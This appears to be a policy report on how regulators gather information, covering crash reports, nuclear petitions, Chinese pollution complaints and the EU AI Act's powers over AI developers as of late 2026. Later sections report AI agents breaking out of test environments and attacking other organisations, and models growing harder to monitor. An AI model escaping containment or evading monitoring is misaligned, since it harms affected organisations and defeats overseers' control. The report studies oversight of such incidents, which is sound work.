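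NHTSA no longer waits for complaints about crashes that involve automated driving. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system had been running in the 30 seconds before impact. A pedestrian hit by such a car can't tell whether a person or software was steering, but the company often can. The order therefore helps NHTSA notice faults and trace them, two steps at which complaints fail.

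NHTSA amended the order for the third time in June 2025, giving companies more time to report serious crashes and excusing them from reporting some less serious ones. Regulators can loosen or tighten reporting requirements, which changes what they learn.

The order is also limited, like the early warning data, by what companies know and choose to write down. A company whose cars automatically send it data will learn of crashes that a company with less connected cars would miss, so it can look more dangerous. Some companies will also lie. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA. A regulator that requires reports still needs to inspect some of the records behind them. NHTSA could have inspected the records behind the early warning data but never did.

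### Petitions about nuclear plants

Unlike NHTSA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at the plants. They walk through the buildings, read the logs and talk to the operators, so the agency can learn about a leaking pipe without waiting for an outsider to report it. Anyone may also petition the NRC under 10 CFR 2.206 to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence or to take other enforcement action.

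A petitioner must give facts that support the request. A board of NRC managers and specialists recommends whether to accept the petition for review, and the director of the responsible office makes the final decision and explains it in writing. The NRC gives a petition far more attention than NHTSA gives a complaint. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) reports that some NRC staff said they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition.

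Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, counted the outcomes since the NRC's creation in 1975:

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but NRC staff took action that addressed the subject | 51 | 12% |
| Denied | 266 | 65% |
| Total | 412 | 100% |

That is about ten petitions a year for the whole country. The inspector general counted 38 in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and found that the NRC had not issued an order in response to any of them.

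"Granted at least in part" can also mean very little. *Memorandum and Order*, a ruling that discusses the process, notes that only 2 of the 387 directors' decisions that NRC staff reviewed granted a petition in whole. In one of those two, which concerned antitrust conditions in the licences of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, the director had only put off a decision until a federal court ruled on related issues.

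### Why the NRC denies most petitions

The NRC might deny most petitions because its inspectors already know about the problems, or because it discounts what outsiders say. In February 2018, the NRC invited a speaker from each side to brief its commissioners (NRC, 2018).

Ginsberg spoke for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. She argued that petitions often duplicate work the NRC's staff have already begun, and that the number of orders is a poor measure of success because an order is the agency's most extreme response. She added that the NRC should not rely largely on citizens to oversee safety. If she is right, a low success rate for petitions is a sign that the inspectors are doing their job.

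Her own figures limit that argument. She reported that 35% of petitions led to new action by NRC staff, which suggests that about a third raised something the agency was not already acting on. That is a high rate for any source of tips, and much higher than the 10% of car complaints that got even a second look at NHTSA. The comparison somewhat favors petitions, since people who write them probably take more care than people who fill in a web form.

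Lochbaum (2018), in *Potential Changes to the 10 CFR 2.206 Process*, spoke for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the NRC. He said the NRC had never granted one of the group's petitions, but that the petitions had helped to resolve numerous safety problems. If so, a count of granted petitions understates what the agency learns from them. He also said the group got better answers to petitions than to letters, because the NRC must answer petitions formally.

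Lochbaum's evidence that the NRC discounts outsiders is mixed. He described a petition about earthquake risks at the North Anna plant in Virginia, where a 2011 earthquake had shaken the ground harder than the plant's design allowed for. In November 2011 the NRC saw no need for immediate action. Four months later it told the plant to look for earthquake weaknesses and correct them without unnecessary delay. The NRC sent the same demand to other American reactors as part of its response to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, so the demand may have had little to do with the petition.

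His comparison of appeal rights is more persuasive. In 2015 NRC staff told the Byron plant in Illinois that it was breaking safety rules. The company appealed to the director of the reactor office, who sided with the staff, and then to the agency's top manager, who overruled the director in September 2016. Directors of the same office also decide petitions about reactors, but a petitioner who loses cannot appeal. The NRC therefore has a way to learn that it was too hard on a company, but no similar check on whether it dismissed a petitioner too readily.

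Some petitioners also complained to the inspector general that when a petition challenges an earlier NRC decision, the staff who made that decision review the petition. Staff found the criteria for rejecting petitions subjective and hard to apply. One criterion lets them reject a petition if a "proceeding" is under way, but does not clearly define the word.

The NRC could find out which explanation is right by checking what its staff had on file about each problem when the petition arrived. In 2003 it committed to assessing the petition process periodically, but the auditors looked for such assessments in 2017 and found none.

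Each explanation is probably true of some petitions. Duplication very likely accounts for many denials, since the process is not meant for issues that the staff have already reviewed and addressed. But an inspector would learn most from petitions arguing that the staff reviewed a problem and got it wrong. More inspectors at the plant could not supply that criticism, and the petition process is badly designed to handle it.

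Petitions can also be too slow to affect a decision. The NRC's *Quarterly Status Report of Public Petitions* (2026) lists two open petitions at the end of 2025, both about the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan. The review board had not yet decided whether to accept either one. Ginsberg gives the NRC's goal for that step as 90 days after managers assign the petition, but the two had waited 218 and 147 days. The delay was partly due to one petitioner, who kept sending new submissions until September. The NRC issued some licensing decisions before it answered him, and he then withdrew 7 of his 13 submissions.

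An earlier petition about Palisades took longer. According to the NRC, three groups filed it in December 2023 and got a decision in August 2025, 20 months later.

### Pollution in China

The best evidence that complaints can work comes from a field experiment in China. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied 24,620 industrial plants that produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. The government requires each plant to meter its air or water pollution and publishes the readings every hour next to the legal limits, so anyone can look up whether a plant is breaking the law.

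More than a third of the monitored firms still violated a standard at some point in 2019. Local regulators could see every violation, but they told the researchers that political leaders wanted economic growth and that regulators often received unofficial orders not to let regulation affect production and jobs. They also worried about protests, which could end an official's career.

The researchers randomly divided the plants into three groups, so later differences between them should come from the complaints:

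- For one plant in seven, the researchers did nothing when it violated a standard.
- For five plants in seven, a volunteer complained privately, by sending the regulator a direct message, using its website or hotline, or phoning the company itself.
- For the remaining one in seven, a volunteer complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator.

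Each day from May to December 2020, an algorithm identified plants whose average emissions over the previous 24 hours exceeded the limits, and graduate students checked the results by hand. Volunteers then filed public and private complaints, with much the same content, about nearly 3,000 violations in total.

Compared with plants the researchers left alone, public complaints reduced violations by more than 60% and private complaints by about 25%. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The improvements came mostly from plants that had often violated the limits before the experiment, especially those that had exceeded them by a wide margin.

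### What ten extra likes did

The researchers then tested whether public complaints work because other people can see them. They hired a social media company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to the boosted posts, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site.

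The regulators already had the emissions readings, so the complaints and likes showed them only that people were angry about a particular plant. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints seem to have shifted regulators' attention from helping the economy grow to avoiding unrest. On coverage, accuracy and timing, the regulators were as well informed before the experiment as during it. Only their use of the information changed, and NHTSA's failure was also in how it used the information it had.

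The large effect of ten purchased likes is worrying because a company could also buy likes to get inspectors to visit its competitor. Likes also measure how many people noticed a post, which is a poor guide to how much harm a factory does. The experiment avoided this problem because its volunteers complained about measured violations at plants chosen by lottery, whereas ordinary complainants choose what to report.

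Complaints could also have drawn inspectors away from other plants and made pollution from those plants worse. To check this, the researchers targeted 95% of plants in some cities and 70% in others. Untargeted plants did no worse in the heavily targeted cities than in the others. Sulphur dioxide in the air was also 3.5% lower in the heavily targeted cities, although the evidence for the sulphur dioxide result is fairly weak.

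Some of the success may not carry over to other places. Almost all the large plants that the researchers visited with inspectors already owned the equipment needed to meet the standards, but sometimes switched it off to save energy. A complaint only had to make them switch it back on, which is much easier than redesigning an ignition switch. Regulators in a country where protests are common and legal might also be less afraid of an angry post.

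### What the complainant can see

The complaints also depended on extensive inspection. Contractors chosen by the environment ministry installed the meters, cameras monitored them for tampering, and officials had to visit at least once a month to check that the equipment worked. A volunteer could report from home that a particular factory had exceeded a pollution limit the day before only because the state had forced the factory to measure its pollution and had published the result.

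Without such measurements, the same officials learned much less from the public. The researchers heard that people often complained about foul smells that nobody could trace to a particular source, and the regulators' internal rules did not require officials to resolve those complaints. Cobalt drivers could at least tell which car had stalled, but they could not see its air bags lose power.

Complaints therefore inform a regulator well only where the law makes the fault visible to the person complaining, and even then officials have to be willing to act.

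## What the law lets a regulator examine inside an AI developer

The factories in the Chinese experiment had to publish their pollution readings. AI developers test their models, but outsiders see only the results that a developer chooses to share or that a law requires it to hand over.

As of the end of 2026, the European Union's AI Act gives officials the widest access. They can demand a developer's documents, test its models with as much access as its own staff have, and block a release in an emergency. They cannot enter a developer's offices to investigate a model or make its engineers answer questions about it. American states mostly depend on what developers report. The US Federal Trade Commission can compel both documents and testimony, but it enforces consumer and competition law and has no general mandate over AI safety.

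### The EU's five steps

The Act's powers cover providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and which other products build on. Article 53 requires all these providers to keep technical documentation. Article 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers of models with *systemic risk* to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

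The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can take five steps to check and enforce these duties:

| Step | When officials can take it | What they can ask for | Protection for the company | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured dialogue | Before a request, an evaluation or a measure | Discussion, for example of internal testing and safeguards | The Act states no duty to take part | None |
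| Request for information (Article 91) | When they need information to assess compliance | Documentation the Act requires, and any other necessary information | Officials must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Fine for refusing, or for incomplete or misleading answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Access to the model | Officials must consult the member states' AI Board and give reasons | Fine for withholding access |
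| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The company can offer binding commitments on systemic risk | Fine for not complying |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A hearing, and review by the EU's Court of Justice | – |

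Officials can skip steps. Dialogue is optional, and an evaluation of systemic risk does not require an earlier request for documents.

### Dialogue and requests for information

Before an evaluation, officials can use a structured dialogue to ask a company about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A company that declines faces no fine, but it has a reason to cooperate because officials can then issue a binding demand.

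Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand information without suspecting a breach, so officials can question companies that nobody has complained about. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) suggested sending requests to every company that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The answers would give officials a baseline and reveal gaps early, whereas waiting for a specific failure would signal that the AI Office only reacts.

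Officials can demand only what they need to assess compliance with the Act. This limits them only mildly when a model has systemic risk, because its provider has a broad duty to assess risks. Providers of smaller models mostly have duties about documentation and copyright, so officials may not be able to ask them about a model's dangerous abilities.

A more serious limit is that the company's authorised representatives or its lawyers write the answers, and the engineer who ran a worrying test may have no part in the reply. The company is responsible for an incomplete or misleading reply, but officials have to notice an omission before they can fine anyone for it. They can reduce the problem by also asking for the original test reports, because lawyers cannot reword a report that already exists.

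There was some confusion about whether companies had to answer the AI Office's first requests, which Mätzler reports were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, a company may ignore a simple request but must not send false answers. For models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

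### When officials can test a model

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the company's answers are insufficient to assess compliance. This gives companies a reason to answer fully, since vague answers could lead to an evaluation. But if a false answer looks complete, officials could consider it sufficient and would then have no grounds to check it.

The gap is smaller for models with systemic risk, because officials can also evaluate those models to investigate the risk, regardless of what the company has answered. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation but isn't required.

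Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send it questions, or through other technical means, "including source code". Source code reveals less about a language model than about ordinary software. It determines how the developer trains and runs the model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and Article 92 does not mention these.

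### What Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles the question of weights. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers themselves, and lists what the Commission may require during an evaluation:

- access through an API, and "internal access"
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
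- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model
- all the levels of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Regulation allows the Commission to ask for more access than a developer's own employees have. An official with the same access as an engineer could probably test the developer's in-house "helpful-only" version of a model and find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

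The Commission's decision must specify the tools, components and deadline, and it can set a minimum connection speed. A safety test may need thousands of runs, and without a minimum, a provider could technically comply by offering a connection too slow to finish them. The provider must also remove any other constraint that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so companies can dispute whether an evaluation requires the access officials request. A developer might object that officials can measure a model's hacking skills through an API and don't need the weights. The officials could reply that they want to know whether someone who stole the weights could easily remove the safeguards, which they can't test through an API. The Regulation requires access rather than a copy, so officials could examine the weights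 on the developer's computers without creating another copy that could be stolen.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track or record officials' access. A developer that could read the logs would learn which dangers worried officials and which questions they asked. It could then train the model to pass those tests, or prepare a defence before officials had finished. But logs also help a company notice an intruder or a careless evaluator, so the Regulation allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

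### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with AI companies. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission only has to weigh these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban on such ties might leave too few experts, since people often learn to test frontier models by working for developers or under agreements with them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

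Companies can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This makes it hard for a developer to delay a test by objecting to the expert. The Commission must check experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and experts must keep what they learn confidential.

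The AI Office is considering closer contact between evaluators and developers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders have nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. The Regulation would let the Commission compel access to systems, but access to staff would still require the company's agreement.

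### From evidence to an order

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission must evaluate a model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it can ask the provider to put safeguards in place against a systemic risk. The company's own documents, however alarming, are not enough.

The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so its wording seems to make these harsher measures easier to request. In practice, the Commission would still have to show that removing the model was "necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably ask why safeguards could not have solved the problem.

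A company can avoid a dispute by offering commitments during a dialogue. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. Under the Implementing Regulation, it can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments, if they prove ineffective, or if the company gave incomplete or misleading information.

The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission take *interim measures*, including an order that keeps a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a broken rule.

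An official who read alarming test results a month before a release would need this power. A dangerous ability alone would not justify the order, but releasing a model without adequate safeguards would probably breach the developer's duty to reduce systemic risk, so officials could often point to a rule that the release would break.

### Fines and the right to reply

The 3% limit on fines exceeds €15 million once a company's worldwide turnover passes €500 million, so it will apply to most frontier developers. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

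He also gives a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse to provide information or access. The European Commission's *Article 101* contains no such limit and applies the 3% maximum to refusals too. Equal limits remove the advantage a guilty company could gain by withholding evidence if refusal carried only a third of the fine for a serious breach.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted case file, except for the Commission's internal documents and some other confidential material, but they may not pass secrets to the company. This procedure takes time, but it probably makes the final decision more accurate because the company has an incentive to find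 mistakes.

The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access or even an invitation to a dialogue restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends before the Court.

By late 2026 the Commission had used only its lighter tools against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' cyberattacks. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report relaying Bloomberg, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or possibly January.

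### Models still inside the company

The attacks happened while the companies were testing their models, so the Act may not have applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Newsit, Bloomberg's sources nevertheless thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Article 55 supports that view, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's *development* as well as its release and use. A company could reply that the duty applies only to a model it has already put on the market, and that an unreleased successor is a different model. If the company is right, the Commission's powers are weakest for models used only in-house, which are also the models outsiders know least about.

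### Offices and interviews

Neither Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 nor the Implementing Regulation allows officials to enter a developer's premises or interview its staff. The access to hosting infrastructure that the Regulation mentions is for examining a model, not searching a building.

The EU did create those powers for some AI systems. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments whose text is on EUR-Lex, added Article 75a to the Act. Under it, AI Office officials can:

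- enter a company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine and copy its books, data and other records
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

Police can help if a company resists. Where national law requires a court's permission to enter, the court checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but it may not review whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office can also impose payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses an inspection or fails to give correct or complete answers. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

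Article 75a covers a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model it runs on. It also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT appears to qualify because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models, but the article does not cover the models themselves.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Officials could enter a developer's European office to find out whether its chatbot breaks that ban, but not to find out whether the model behind the chatbot helps people attack power stations.

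Officials who inspect a chatbot might be able to use what they learn about its model. Article 75a limits the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules for models. But officials must tell the developer the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the developer could argue in court that the chatbot was a pretext for inspecting the model.

The location of the premises also limits what an inspection can reach. Most frontier developers have their headquarters and main research teams in the United States or China, so an inspector in Europe may find sales staff and lawyers rather than the people who trained the model.

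Article 75a also allows officials to order a company to keep documents. Articles 91 and 92 give them no explicit power to stop a developer from deleting records before an expected investigation of its model.

### What companies must report about incidents

Providers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has published a form for these reports (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

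California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. If a breach like the Medicare one had happened in Europe and counted as serious, the EU code might have required a report within 5 days. OpenAI took at least 29 days. SB 53 would probably not have required a report. It covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that copies files from a government server without hurting anyone doesn't clearly fit.

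Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, said developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also file confidential summaries about internal deployment. The statute gives officials no right to test a model or enter an office. The attorney general can subpoena records under the state's general investigative laws, but usually needs some reason to investigate.

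New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor can check a company's summaries against the records behind them, which SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to do. How much officials learn will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

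The Federal Trade Commission has older and stronger tools. It can issue a *civil investigative demand*, which requires a company to produce documents, answer written questions and provide witnesses to testify under oath. It can also order companies to file special reports on their business, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of a breach. A company can ask the commission to cancel or narrow a civil investigative demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to go to court to enforce the demand.

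American officials can therefore question an AI developer's staff under oath, while EU officials investigating a model cannot. But the American questions must relate to consumer protection or competition. A company that promised its customers a safe model and hid bad test results may have deceived them, but one that made no promises and kept a dangerous model in-house would be much harder to investigate. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*).

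Congress has not given any federal agency powers like those in the EU. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bill, so officials cannot use any power in it unless Congress passes it.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could stop cooperating when an auditor found something embarrassing.

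### Britain and South Korea

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it has no statutory powers and needs developers' agreement. The government's September 2026 *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on frontier AI that would change this.

Britain's data-protection regulator can demand information, inspect how a company handles personal data, and obtain a warrant to enter premises. A 2025 law added a power to require interviews. The regulator could use these powers to find out, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on medical records, but not whether the model helps people make weapons, unless personal data was also involved.

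South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter a developer's offices, which the EU's rules for models do not, but its penalties are much smaller than the EU's. If the science ministry suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint, it can demand records and send officials to examine them at the company's offices. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too little to matter to a large developer, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

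The table compares these powers in December 2026. "Reported" means that the company must supply the information but writes the account itself.

| | EU, for models | US Federal Trade Commission | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | UK | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training process | Compelled | Compelled in consumer or competition cases | Absent | Absent | Voluntary; compelled for personal data | Compelled after suspicion or a complaint |
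| Internal evaluations | Compelled | Compelled in consumer or competition cases | Reported in summary | Reported in summary | Voluntary | Reported; compelled after suspicion or a complaint |
| Safety records | Incidents reported; other records compelled | Compelled in consumer or competition cases | Reported | Reported | Voluntary | Reported; compelled after suspicion or a complaint |
| Staff and premises | Absent; compelled for some AI systems | Testimony compelled; no general right of entry | Absent | Absent | Voluntary; compelled for personal data | Entry compelled after suspicion or a complaint |

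## What AI regulators have learned with and without these powers

The European Commission could not compel answers from model developers before 2 August 2026, so comparing its dealings with them before and after that date gives a rough idea of what compulsion adds. Britain has two more cases to compare, a data-protection regulator that has legal powers but mostly talked to developers, and a testing institute that has no legal powers. The evidence is thin because most of it comes from a single year, the developers' answers are confidential, and there is no comparison group of similar developers without a regulator.

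### Asking to see a model

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments. By May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether officials had asked for access.

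OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Neither company had to show officials anything, so the results differed because the companies made different choices. OpenAI also chose which model to offer, and a company that can choose could offer the model that worries it least.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to hesitate. Giving more people access to a model that is good at hacking creates a security risk. When a journalist asked how the Commission would protect such access, Regnier said only that it would take the necessary precautions. He had also not settled which of three EU bodies would receive OpenAI's model.

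Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The Commission could not yet compel the company to do this, but companies knew that access would become mandatory in August. The months before August are therefore a poor example of oversight without powers, because companies had a reason to stay on good terms with officials who would soon be able to fine them.

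A willing developer may also be unable to cooperate. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that US export restrictions had halted Mythos by August because of its hacking abilities. If such restrictions cover European officials, the EU could demand access that US law forbids a developer to give.

By early December the Commission had not yet used its power to test a model, so it is too early to compare what officials learn from compulsory and voluntary testing.

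### A duty without a penalty

The duty to publish training-data summaries allows a better comparison, because only the power to enforce it changed. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise providers that did not.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the required training data summaries. Four of the five summaries graded from other developers passed, and the one for Apertus, an open-source model from Switzerland, got top marks. Small teams had complied, so the task was probably not too hard for the largest companies. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that these companies took advantage of the year without enforcement.

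The Commission had also asked some developers informally about copyright and received no reply. In August, after a year of relying on goodwill, it sent formal demands to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary or had not answered, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, later put the number at about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

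Officials could discover these gaps without an inspection power, since anyone can see that a company has not published a document, but they needed the power to get the document. Because the summaries must be public, outsiders can also check whether the demands worked by counting how many of the companies publish one.

### The first compulsory questions about safety

The Commission sent a separate set of requests to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

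Officials asked how each company would stop a person or an AI system from stealing its model, and how it monitored use of the model after release. They also asked how much access each company gave outside evaluators and what it did with their safety recommendations. Few outsiders could have complained about any of this, because weak protection harms nobody until someone steals the model, and customers cannot tell whether a developer ignored an evaluator's advice.

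Virkkunen said the Commission's requests also included guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. A company that had run a weak evaluation would therefore learn what officials expected of the next one.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because officials had already been in close dialogue with some. The Commission therefore believes talks can sometimes make a formal request unnecessary. OpenAI received a request even though it had volunteered access to a model in May.

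The closest thing to a direct test of voluntary disclosure is a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the report, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office judged the documents insufficient before sending its requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified this. Officials with a new power may also be quick to find voluntary answers inadequate, and outsiders cannot check their judgment without seeing the documents.

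The companies had replied by 9 November, 11 weeks after the requests, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers. The public doesn't know whether those answers contained anything missing from the voluntary documents.

### Counting the escapes

The Act requires companies to report security incidents to the AI Office, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so when their agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Their reports did not show how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

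The AI Office then asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Act's scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

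| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the powers began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 0 |
| 24 August | It sends its first requests | 22 |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | 68 |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic its questions about incidents | 96 |
| 24 November | Both companies' replies arrive | 114 |
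| 4 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies | 124 |

Virkkunen gave the date of the incident questions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places them in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the date of the replies.

The request for a full list was a good use of the power, because incident reports arrive one at a time and don't show how many are missing. But a company can only list the breaches it has found. Anthropic found three after reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The attack on Hugging Face apparently prompted that review, not a question from a regulator. A compulsory question might lead other developers to run a similar review.

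Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have received the incident questions, although others had incidents too. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen had also named Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. Officials may have approached the others informally. If not, they have asked for a full count only from the two companies they had already heard most about.

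The questions also came about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's reading of the law may make such delays hard to avoid. An unnamed official said the Commission would not apply the rules while a model was being tested, but would apply them if the model escaped and affected the EU market. Officials could then enforce the containment rules only after a model had escaped. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for testing would prevent enforcement even then.

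By early December, the requests had not led to any publicly announced finding of a breach, order to fix a problem or fine. Four months is a short time for a new enforcement system, and the questions may already have had an effect, because a company that has to tell a regulator what it changed after an incident has a strong reason to change something.

### Britain's data-protection regulator

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models (also called general-purpose models) under a strategy it adopted in 2025. The programme originally covered 11 developers, and the ICO published its results on 8 October 2026.

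According to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026), ten of the developers have made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards.

The ICO found significant gaps in the developers' practices, some of which complainants would have struggled to notice. For example, it set new expectations for "legitimate interests assessments", in which a company weighs its reasons for using personal data against the interests of the people concerned. Someone whose old forum posts are in a training set probably doesn't know it, and is unlikely to see the company's internal reasoning about whether it could use them. The ICO could find out how much supervision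 added by comparing its findings with the complaints it had already received.

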